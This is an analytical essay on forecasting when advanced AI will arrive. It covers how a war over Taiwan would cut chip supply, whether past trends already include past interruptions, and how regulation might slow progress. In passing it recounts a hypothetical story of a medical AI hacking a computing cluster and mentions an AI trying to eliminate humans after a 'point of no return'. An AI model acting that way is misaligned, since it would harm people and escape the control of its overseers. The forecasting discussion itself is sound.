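A war over Taiwan could close the factories that now make nearly all AI chips, while a crash in AI investment would stop chipmakers from building new ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a Chinese invasion of the island was the most likely reason for transformative AGI to miss their deadline. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Such a war would affect AI mainly through the supply of new chips, so a forecaster can model it in more detail than a pandemic.

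### How much of the supply is in Taiwan

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but don't manufacture them. TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI chips, and most of its plants are in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI.

Figures for Taiwan's share of chipmaking vary with what they measure. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) gives over 78% of the foundry market, the business of making chips to other companies' designs. TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) gives 66% of the world's advanced capacity. TrendForce counts processes of 16 nanometres or finer as advanced, but the leading AI chips of 2025 used processes of 3 to 5 nanometres, according to Epoch AI. AI developers therefore depend on Taiwan more than the 66% suggests.

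TSMC is also building in Arizona, where its first plant is increasing its output of 4-nanometre chips (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). TSMC plans to move equipment into the second plant in late 2026 and into the third in September 2027. It has raised its planned American investment from $165 billion to $265 billion, enough for twelve plants (Chen, *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*, 2026). President Trump has claimed the United States could capture half of the world's chip market. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that American capacity would not match that of Taiwan, where TSMC plans sixteen plants (*TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US*, 2026).

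A plant in Arizona can't replace one in Taiwan if its processors still have to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Every processor that TSMC makes in Arizona for Nvidia's Blackwell chips does, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*. Epoch AI estimates that memory and packaging limited AI chip production in 2025 more than processors did.

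Intel and Samsung can also make advanced chips. Both had 2-nanometre products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But the same report describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity, so they could not simply take over TSMC's orders. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that adapting a chip design to another company's process takes a long time.

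China could not easily keep the plants running either. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said an invasion would make them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software. A long blockade could also cut the plants off from these suppliers without damaging the plants themselves.

### How Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached 30%

The war estimate in their chain of ten probabilities starts with six superforecasters. In July 2021 the group's median was a 14% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that the risk would stay constant and extended it to fifteen years:

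1 − 0.86³ ≈ 36%

They considered this a reasonable figure for an invasion. However, a naval clash could kill 100 people and leave every chip plant working, so 36% is too high as an estimate of the chance of losing the chips. The figure also covers only the fifteen years from 2021 to 2036, while their deadline was 2043, which makes it too low. Over twenty years, the same rate gives 45%.

They also used three annual polls in which 6%, 11% and 7% of international relations experts predicted a conflict within a year. Treating the average, 8%, as an annual probability gives a 71% risk over fifteen years. This is weak evidence, since the share of experts who expect a war is not the probability of one.

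Having lived through about 35 years of relative peace, the two leaned towards lower figures of perhaps 30% for a war over Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They then settled on a 40% chance of severe war, because a country close to AGI would give its rivals a reason to attack. It isn't clear how much of the 40% comes from that argument. If the Taiwan and global war risks are independent, they combine to 37%, and the argument adds three points. If any global war would begin over Taiwan, they combine to 30%, and it adds ten.

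The 10% looks high compared with a more recent estimate. In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger put the chance of nuclear war over Taiwan at 0.9%. They multiply a 37% chance of invasion within ten years, a 50% chance that the United States intervenes and a 5% chance that the fighting turns nuclear. Their estimate covers only one route to a global war and half the period that the 10% covers, but it suggests that most of the risk to AI comes from conventional fighting.

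Finally, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged that a severe war would have a 75% chance of delaying AGI past the deadline:

40% × 75% = 30%

The 75% implies a long delay. They expected that AGI, if it came by 2043, would most probably arrive in the last five years before that deadline. If it were equally likely to arrive at any point in those years, each year of delay would push a fifth of arrivals past the deadline. Reaching 75% would therefore take a delay of almost four years, or longer if some wars start too late to matter. A 20-month delay would push only a third of arrivals past the deadline, and the derailment probability would fall from 30% to 13%.

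### Current forecasts of invasion and blockade

Forecasters have kept updating these odds. By November 2025, 886 people had answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) on the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecast at that time was a 10% chance of an invasion before 2028. Early in 2025, Metaculus had given a 35% chance of an invasion before 2035. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) shows a consensus of 1% for an invasion, blockade or attack within six months. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* records a price on the betting market Polymarket that implies a 13% chance.

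The last column of the table converts each forecast into a constant hazard rate, so that forecasts over different periods can be compared.

| Forecast | Made | Event | Probability | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six superforecasters | July 2021 | Conflict with 100+ deaths within five years | 14% | 3% |
| Metaculus | May 2023 | Invasion before 2035 | 40% | 4% |
| Metaculus | Early 2025 | Invasion before 2035 | 35% | 4% |
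| Metaculus | November 2025 | Invasion before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | November 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack within six months | 1% | 2% |
| Polymarket | Mid-2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 13% | 9% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Blockade before 2035 | 70% | 13% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate of a 40% chance of severe war over twenty years works out to about 2.6% a year, which is lower than most of these estimates. The Polymarket figure may be too high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that betting markets can misprice unlikely events, partly because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere. McGuire, who came fourth of 3,909 entrants in a Metaculus tournament on the war in Ukraine, also thinks the forecasts of invasion are a little too high, and gives 25% over ten years, compared with 37% from about 800 forecasters.

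The blockade forecast could matter more than any of the invasion forecasts, because a blockade may be a more likely way to lose the chip supply. A model that includes only the invasion rate omits that risk. However, only 90 people contributed to the blockade forecast, and a short blockade might do little harm to chip production.

The risk also probably changes over time. American officials consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They cite an anti-corruption campaign that has set back China's military and Beijing's wish to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. They see more danger afterwards, especially if the governing party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins again. The annual American intelligence assessment had concluded in March that China had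 no plan to invade in 2027 and no "fixed timeline" for unification (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026).

A forecaster could represent this by setting the chance of an invasion at 1% in 2027 and 5% a year from 2028. The cumulative chance is then 1% by the end of 2027 and 31% by the end of 2034. A constant 4% a year gives a similar chance by the end of 2034 (28%), but one four times as high by the end of 2027 (4%).

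### What happens to compute when new supply falls

A war over Taiwan would not switch off the chips already running in data centres elsewhere. It would cut the number of new ones. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute is 1 when the war starts and would otherwise double every year, and the war cuts additions by 90%. After t years:

compute without the war = 2^t

compute with the war = 1 + 0.1 × (2^t − 1)

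When the shortage ends after 20 months, compute is at 1.22 instead of the 3.17 it would have reached without the war. Normal growth would have reached 1.22 in three to four months, so compute is about 17 months behind.

The 90% is an assumption, but others have used similar figures. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a simulation based on *AI 2027*, assumes that American AI companies receive new compute 12 to 18 times more slowly after an invasion, a cut of 92% to 94%. The earlier of its two invasion dates, March 2026, passed without a war, but the method works for any date.

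Estimates of how long the shortage would last differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a LessWrong forum post, cites a report that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. A reader replied that one of these estimates dated from 2022 and that the United States had since made its supply more secure.

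The effect of a long shortage depends heavily on whether the surviving factories can expand. A 90% cut could mean that additions are always a tenth of what they would have been, so they still double every year, or that they stay at a tenth of their pre-war level because the survivors can't expand.

| Length of shortage | Compute behind if surviving supply keeps doubling | Compute behind if surviving supply stays flat |
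|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 17 months | 18 months |
| 5 years | 3.0 years | 4.6 years |
| 10 years | 3.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 15 years | 3.3 years | 14 years |

If supply keeps doubling every year, compute never falls more than 3.3 years behind, which is how long a tenfold increase takes. The simulation assumes this continued doubling, so it would understate the damage from a long shortage in which factories could not expand. The table also does not account for the many original chips that would wear out over 15 years.

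The gap can shrink or grow after the shortage ends. If production jumps to where it would have been without the war, a 17-month gap shrinks to about five months by three years after the war starts. If production only returns to its pre-war level and then doubles each year, the gap grows to almost 20 months. The second case is more plausible if the plants have been destroyed, because companies would have to replace the old capacity before adding to it.

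These are delays in compute. If algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, as in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, AI progress is also delayed by about 17 months. If algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, the delay is about six months.

### A war that isn't about AI

Forecasters who do include a war over Taiwan often treat it as a consequence of AI. In *AI 2027*, China considers an invasion or a blockade only because the United States has more compute. The LessWrong post mentions another scenario, in which China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, after American cyberattacks on its AI projects.

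The post's author argues that China has older reasons to act against Taiwan and could do so before either government takes AGI seriously. China has been building landing barges and rehearsing with civilian ferries. Its leaders may expect slower growth and an ageing population to weaken it later, and Xi Jinping, who was 72, might want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 22% chance of invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The author thought 22% was a little high and had bet accordingly.

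If the author is right, much of the risk comes from causes other than AI, so slow AI futures face more of it in total than fast ones. If AI causes the war, even a fast future could be dangerous. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' numbers fit the first view better than their argument does, since AI accounts for at most ten percentage points of their 40% estimate.

The author accepts that a model may leave out a war over Taiwan, but wants forecasters to state the omission and estimate the risk. The AI Futures Project's all-things-considered forecasts did not mention such a war. The complaint was fair, because those forecasts were meant to cover what the models omitted. The project later decided to forecast progress "as fast as is technically feasible", which makes the omission clear but still gives readers no estimate of the risk.

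The most obvious objection is that AI may arrive before an invasion. The post originally implied that the *AI 2027* forecasters had come to expect AI to take off in the 2030s, but the author changed this to "some of the forecasters" after Kokotajlo called it misleading. The forecasters' dates have since moved much earlier. At the two-step rate above, there would be a 1% chance of an invasion before a superhuman AI researcher due at the end of 2027, and a 31% chance of one before superintelligence due at the end of 2034, the date in the model the author was using. The argument is therefore much weaker for people who share the forecasters' latest view, but not for anyone who expects the milestone in the 2030s.

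### Factories elsewhere and military priority

Taiwan should also matter less as chipmakers build plants elsewhere. If a war removed 55% of new supply instead of 90% for 20 months, compute would end up eight months behind instead of 17. In 2024 TrendForce expected Taiwan's share of advanced capacity to fall to 55% by 2027. But another TrendForce projection, reported by SemiMedia, has Taiwan's share of advanced output falling to about 55% only by 2030. Even then, as long as plants elsewhere rely on Taiwan for packaging, a war could remove more than 55% of new AI chips.

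Plants elsewhere help only if the war doesn't reach them. The forecasters that McGuire and Ottinger cite gave a 62% chance that the United States would intervene against an invasion. The LessWrong post raises the possibility that China would then disable American plants with cyberattacks and that the United States would retaliate against Chinese ones.

War could also speed up AI if governments made it a military priority. In the simulation, the American government gives the leading company its rivals' compute, multiplying that company's compute by 2.5. That equals 16 months of growth at one doubling a year, so the company would end a 20-month shortage less than a month behind schedule. But the transfer can happen only once, and after a five-year shortage with flat supply, the company would still be more than three years behind.

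Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn that armed forces might instead take chips away from AI research. The LessWrong author expects attacks on data centres if governments come to see AI as decisive. Traders in one small play-money market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, gave an 18% chance that military research would outweigh the loss of chips.

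## Whether past trends already include past interruptions

Many timeline forecasts extend a trend from past data, and that data covers years with wars, recessions and shortages. If those events slowed progress, the trend is already less steep than it would have been without them. A forecaster who then also allows for future interruptions may be counting the effect of interruptions twice.

### The double-counting argument

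The argument has three premises:

1. A trend averages over everything that happened during the period it covers, including the bad years.
2. Interruptions happened during that period.
3. Future interruptions will be about as frequent and as damaging as past ones.

Suppose a technology doubles in ability every year when nothing disturbs it, but a war stopped progress for two of the past ten years. It doubled eight times in ten years, so the measured doubling time is 15 months. Eight more doublings at that pace would take ten years, which already allows for another two-year stoppage. A forecaster who adds two years for the risk of war counts that risk twice and gets twelve years.

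The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil makes a stronger claim, that wars and depressions never slowed the growth of computing. If he is right, the past trend includes no slowdowns from such events. A forecaster would still make no adjustment for them, but only because they don't affect growth.

### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil plots how many calculations per second a dollar could buy, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 American census. He uses a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he says the curve shows no effect from the Great Depression, the world wars or the Cold War, and he later repeated this at the Council on Foreign Relations. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), a blog post with a version of the chart, calls the pace of innovation "exogenous to the economy". Its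 sequel, *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), advises businesses to plan for another 20 years of the same growth.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus found a large break in the trend at about 1944. Before the Second World War, the productivity of computing grew by about 3% a year, roughly as fast as the rest of the economy. Afterwards it grew many times faster. This acceleration, the biggest change in the series, coincided with the war, which Kurzweil says had no visible effect on the trend. The war may have caused part of it, since codebreaking and other military work created demand for fast machines.

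The data for the Depression and the First World War are too poor to support either view. Nordhaus collected data on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considers the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of how well early machines performed differ by up to a factor of three. If computing had been improving by 3% a year, a ten-year halt would have left it behind its earlier trend by a factor of only 1.3, so the Depression could have stopped progress for a decade without the data clearly showing it.

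Kurzweil thinks growth was faster in that period, with computing power doubling every three years. At that rate, a ten-year halt would leave a tenfold gap. Each step on the vertical axis of the 2024 chart is a factor of 100, so the gap would be half a step on a chart more than ten steps high. The chart also plots only the best machines of their day, so a halt would appear as a wider space between two dots, which is easy to overlook.

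The curve also leaves out spending, so a recession could halve spending on computers and delay AI without changing the curve. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a fall in American patent applications, which suggests that the Depression reduced inventive effort, whatever its effect on the price of calculation.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil writes that after a recession the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been. If AI did the same, an interruption would delay only the milestones due during the slump. But his simplest model of computing doesn't behave this way. In it, knowledge of how to build computers (W) grows in proportion to itself:

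dW/dt = c × W

If work stops for two years and then resumes, W grows at its old rate from the level where it stopped, so it stays two years behind its earlier trend. To catch up, people would have to work harder after the pause than they otherwise would have, and the equation has no term for that.

Kurzweil's 2005 forecast was also wrong by more than most recessions would explain. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2023, but according to the newsletter *Halfway to the Singularity*, his own data for that year fell short by two orders of magnitude. His formula gives the lower figure for 2016, so computing was more than six years behind his schedule, despite no world war or depression in the meantime. The formula assumes that growth keeps accelerating, whereas Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation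 had fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

Growth also varied earlier in the computer age. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes an earlier version of Nordhaus's study, in which performance improved by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by about 80% a year after 1980. But computing kept growing quickly through every recession since 1945, which is decent evidence that ordinary recessions don't stop it, but weak evidence about worse disruptions.

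### Shocks within the AI trends

The trends that AI forecasters use are short. METR's trend in time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, starts with GPT-2 in 2019, and Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the world's AI computing capacity starts in 2022. Four large shocks have occurred since 2019.

| Shock | Period | Visible effect on AI trends |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 pandemic | From early 2020 | None, but there are very few data points |
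| Global chip shortage | About 2020 to 2023 | None, but there are very few data points |
| Rise in American interest rates from near zero to over 5% | March 2022 to mid-2023 | None; sales of AI chips surged in 2023 |
| American export controls on AI chips for China | From October 2022 | None among the leading models |

The first two rows are weak evidence. The only models from before 2023 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) are GPT-2, GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-3.5 (2022), so a halt of several months between the last two would not show in the data.

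The slope of the trend also doesn't show whether past interruptions slowed progress. METR estimates that time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, with a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days. If the pandemic and the chip shortage delayed progress by six months over those seven years, the doubling time without them would have been about 182 days. If they delayed it by a full year, the doubling time would have been about 168 days. Both figures are inside METR's interval, so the data are compatible with either a lost year or no loss.

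There is more data for the later shocks. METR's estimate of the doubling time falls to 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Progress therefore sped up while borrowing became more expensive. Higher interest rates may still have slowed it somewhat, but the investment boom that followed ChatGPT could have hidden the effect, because the trend shows only the net result of both.

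Export controls could slow Chinese developers without affecting METR's trend, which follows the best models from any country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. In an earlier issue, Stewart (2026) cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia despite the controls, and reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. A forecast of when a Chinese company will reach a milestone therefore needs a trend fitted to Chinese models.

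The choice of data can matter more than any of these shocks. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during the surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually do so too. A forecaster who extends 3.3-fold annual growth expects 36 times today's compute in three years, but at 2.5-fold growth, reaching that level would take almost four years.

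Forecasters often prefer recent data because it better reflects the current pace, but a recent trend contains fewer interruptions. A forecaster who uses the 89-day doubling time can't argue that the trend already allows for a pandemic, because the data starts after Covid-19 had stopped disrupting most work. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months for their *AI 2027* model, after weighing METR's seven-month estimate for 2019–2025 against faster, more recent ones. METR's estimate covers the Covid-19 years, although their forecast assumes no pandemic. If Covid-19 slowed AI, a forecast that excludes pandemics should use a slightly faster trend than the one METR measured.

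### The trends in late 2026

AI progressed faster in 2026 than the trend from 2019 to 2025, despite outside events such as the Iran war, the helium shortage and several pauses by AI companies. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, while the earlier trend implied slightly less than 20. By early March the estimate for the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts "much too conservative".

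Later evidence supports this. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in November, scoring higher than an earlier trend would have predicted. Compute spending has also kept growing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year.

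A delay of a few months in 2026 would still be hard to detect. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate.

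The long-run slope is more certain than any one measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data can therefore support a forecast of average growth but can't show whether a particular war or shortage delayed progress by three months.

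### What seven quiet years can rule out

A trend includes the average effect of a rare event only if it covers enough time for the event to happen. From 2019 to 2026, no interruption visibly set AI back by a year or more. If the chance of such an interruption is p each year, the chance of seven years without one is (1 − p)^7. This falls to 5% when p is about 35%:

(1 − 0.35)^7 ≈ 0.05

At 95% confidence, seven quiet years therefore rule out only hazards above about 35% a year. Hardly anyone expects severe interruptions that often. Seven quiet years would happen 48% of the time if the hazard were 10% a year, and 81% of the time if it were 3%. Ruling out a 3% hazard at the same confidence would take about 98 quiet years.

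The years without an interruption should slightly lower a forecaster's estimate of the annual risk of one. Suppose the forecaster began by thinking the risk was equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year, an average of 3%. After seven years without an interruption, the average falls to about 2.7%.

The same record is more informative about how much delay an event causes. Covid-19 probably delayed AI by no more than a year. That is a reason to expect little delay from another pandemic of the same severity, but a much weaker reason to expect little from the kind Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind, which would kill a far larger share of humanity.

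### Trends that people stop extending

Forecasters tend to study technologies that are still improving, which makes interruptions look rarer than they are. Suppose 100 technologies each face a 3% annual risk that some outside event stops their progress for good. After 30 years, about 40 are still improving. A researcher who studies only those 40 will find 1,200 combined years of progress without a stoppage, and could conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.25% a year, which is one-twelfth of the true risk.

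People can stop paying attention to a trend once it fails, as happened with the speed of computer processors. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, grew exponentially until 2004, when chips began to produce more heat than they could withstand. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book had projected that the growth would continue. Chipmakers instead put several processors on each chip, so the number of transistors per chip kept growing, and people who wanted an exponential trend could use transistor counts. A physical limit ended the growth in clock speed, but people can just as easily lose interest in a trend that a law or a war ends.

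### Dependence on a few suppliers

The third premise, that future interruptions will resemble past ones, is doubtful for chips. Kurzweil counts four technologies that kept computing growing before the integrated circuit. When several technologies and many manufacturers compete, the loss of one factory or country may do little to slow the field. Today nearly all the leading AI chip designers depend on TSMC's plants in Taiwan, so a regional war could do more damage to computing than the much larger wars on Kurzweil's chart.

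METR's trend covers years in which AI depended on a few very efficient chip plants in Taiwan, but no war happened there in those years. The trend therefore includes the benefit of relying on those plants but not the harm of losing them.

### What a forecaster should still adjust for

A forecaster should adjust a trend for the difference between past and future interruption rates, and for events larger than any the trend covers. For ordinary interruptions, let d be the hazard rate times the mean delay, which gives the average years of delay for each year of undisturbed progress. Then, on average:

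adjusted time = trend time × (1 + future d) ÷ (1 + past d)

If the future rate of interruptions equals the past rate, the trend needs no adjustment. If the future rate is higher, for example because more capable AI provokes more pauses, only the increase lengthens the forecast.

Suppose a trend puts a milestone five years away, and ordinary shocks have cost 0.05 years of delay for each year of progress. The forecaster expects these to continue, and also sees a 4% annual chance of a war over Taiwan that would delay AI by 17 months. The war adds 0.04 × 17 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.06 to the future rate:

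5 × 1.11 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 5.3 years

The average delay to add is a little over three months. A forecaster who added both kinds of interruption to the trend without dividing by 1.05 would add more than six months. A full arrival distribution should include the war as a separate event, because most futures contain no war and a few contain a long delay.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* projects a slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth. METR's trend contains no such slowdown, so forecasts that extend the trend also need a separate adjustment for it.

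METR's data also limit how large the double-counting error can be. If past shocks delayed progress by at most one year in seven, a forecaster who counts them again in full adds at most about nine months to the forecast for a milestone five years away, and less than two months for one a year away.

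## Regulation and backlash as responses to AI progress

Governments had little reason to restrict AI while it was weak, so the lack of restrictions in the past is poor evidence of how they will treat it when it is strong. Because AI progress can itself provoke laws and pauses, a forecaster who assumes the same chance of a slowdown every year will put the delays in the wrong years.

### A hazard that rises with capability

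Let c(t) be AI's capability at time t, and let h(c) be the hazard rate of a serious slowdown when AI has that capability. Then:

P(slowdown before T) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(c(t)) dt)

Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is 1% a year while AI assists programmers, 5% once AI writes nearly all the code, and 20% once AI does most AI research. Each stage lasts one year in a fast future and three years in a slow one. The last column spreads the slow future's total risk evenly over its nine years.

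| Chance of a slowdown by the end of the stage | Fast future | Slow future | Slow future, fixed 8.7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assists programmers | 1% | 3% | 23% |
| AI writes nearly all the code | 6% | 16% | 41% |
| AI does most AI research | 23% | 54% | 54% |

The fixed rate gives the right total risk but greatly overstates the risk to the first milestone. Extending today's 1% rate over the nine years would instead give a total risk of 9%, when the true figure is 54%.

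After three years, the chance of a slowdown is 23% in the fast future and 3% in the slow one. But a slowdown before the final milestone is more likely in the slow future, because AI spends longer at each dangerous level.

Governments also take time to act. Suppose h is the rate of events alarming enough to cause a slowdown, and a binding limit takes effect 18 months after each one. Only alarms that come at least 18 months before the milestone can delay it. The chance of a slowdown before the milestone falls from 54% to 38% in the slow future, and from 23% to 3% in the fast one. If the response took one month, the chance in the fast future would be 22%. On short timelines, forecasters should therefore pay most attention to those who can act within weeks, usually the companies themselves.

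### Reasons to expect a strong reaction

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the risk of regulation to rise "massively" once AGI is in sight. They imagine a time when computers can think and talk and are rapidly getting cheaper, people fear for their jobs, and governments worry about national security. They expect the risk of war to rise in the same way, since Russia, for example, might lash out if an American AGI threatened its export market and military power.

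Many forecasts leave out such reactions. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that people too often predict that others will "sleepwalk" into a disaster they could avoid. Examples include Marx's expectation that ruling classes would do nothing to avert revolution, and predictions about the Y2K computer bug. Schubert suggests that this happens because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it, and because people confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. An AI forecaster who extends a compute trend and ignores the politics could make the same mistake and predict too early a date.

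Readers of the post replied with cases where people did sleepwalk, including the First World War, the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis. One pointed out that a fair test would need a representative sample of predictions, which is hard to collect. Schubert then listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- the disaster comes too fast for people to react
- people can't easily see whether it is coming
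- voters care more about immediate problems
- conflict or free-riding prevents cooperation
- the problem is technically harder than people first thought

Schubert suggests that AGI may be a danger that is hard to see coming. If AI research is automated in 2027, the speed of events and the rivalry between companies and states would also make people less likely to respond in time. Sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster, is therefore a better reason to adjust a forecast for 2040 than one for 2027.

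*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) criticises stories that assume "an inattentive humanity". In one such story, by Marius Hobbhahn, a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster and the public forgets about it within days, as it would an oil spill. Schubert had replied that people understand oil spills, whereas this harm would come from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year. Barnett expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI improved, which corresponds to a rising h(c).

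Barnett also gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 that include sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Even if it does, the delay could be small, since a company might need only weeks to run the tests. Barnett based this prediction partly on President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Regulation can weaken while AI improves, so h depends on who governs as well as on capability.

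### Reasons the reaction may not delay the milestone

The political response to AI appears to have been slow. In July 2026 Axios' *First look* described Congress as gridlocked. Public concern grew more slowly than *AI 2027* had predicted, at least in the survey its forecasters chose to track it. In August Lifland and colleagues called this their biggest predictive error, although they thought AI had become more salient and that the survey might be a poor measure.

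Meanwhile, the time available for a response has shrunk. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November all the forecasters in Lifland and colleagues thought 2027 likely. If they are right, legislators have about a year less to respond than the August forecast implied. The AI Futures Project argues that the American government could already require companies to slow down with little setup time, so the obstacle is mostly political will.

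The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped developing AI, because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. An American law stopping development would therefore delay the world's first advanced AI by at most about a year. The project thinks international agreements could delay it by years, and potentially decades.

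In the online discussion where Barnett described a timeline model in late 2022, one participant expected regulation to delay the wide use of transformative AI, but not the date when AI could cause a catastrophe. Another objected that a tax on chips would lengthen timelines. The first agreed, but thought such rules would be much harder to pass than rules against replacing workers. Even a 100% chip tax might delay AI by only months, according to the calculation given earlier.

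Barnett forecast when the world economy would grow by more than 30% a year, which requires people to use AI widely. The median was 2047, or 2037 if nothing caused delays. The ten-year difference allowed for catastrophes, model errors and regulation. Barnett had cut the estimated delay from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10. The same ten-year allowance would be wrong for the Automated Coder, because an AI company could build and use it without any customer's permission.

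*The Pacing of the Frontier*, a 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who notes that no American law explicitly stops a company from letting AI improve itself indefinitely. Even a mild rule could matter if it applied to laboratories. For example, Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a stricter rule that would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would cause a longer delay if AI research accelerates quickly, because a nine-month-old model would then be much further behind the newest models. So the length of a delay, as well as the chance of one, can depend on how fast AI is improving.

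### Alexander's estimate of the gap between capability and use

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a median estimate of ten years between AI being able to do most knowledge-work jobs and its actual use in half of them. He attributes the long tail of this estimate, and much of the probability between three and ten years, to regulation.

Alexander's ten-year median is based on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after it became invaluable for them. Alexander shortens this because AI has so far spread faster. The main evidence on regulation is that it has delayed Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years. Alexander also expects AI to first enter jobs that need no government approval, and expects its success there to persuade regulators to allow it in other jobs. One company in one industry is weak evidence for how long regulation would delay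 AI across all office work, and lawyers or doctors may defend their professions more effectively than taxi drivers did.

The diffusion gap doesn't affect the date of AGI itself. Alexander's median AGI date of 2034 assumes no nuclear war and no international pause on AI research, according to the essay's footnotes.

Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the "point of no return", when humans could no longer stop an AI that tried to eliminate them. Such a pause could gain 20 to 50 years. The 40% estimate allows for a change of government and for a "warning shot", an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks did. If the United States opened negotiations now, Alexander would give them only a 15% chance of success.

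The pause might come after AGI, since Alexander's median gap between AGI and the point of no return is ten years. The unconditional median for AGI therefore depends on how much of the 40% probability falls on a pause before AGI. The table assumes that such a pause delays AGI by at least 20 years and is equally likely in fast and slow futures. It interpolates linearly between Alexander's 50% date of 2034 and 75% date of 2045.

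| Chance of a long pause before AGI | Unconditional median for AGI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2034 |
| 10% | About 2036 |
| 20% | 2039 or 2040 |
| 40% | After 2045 |

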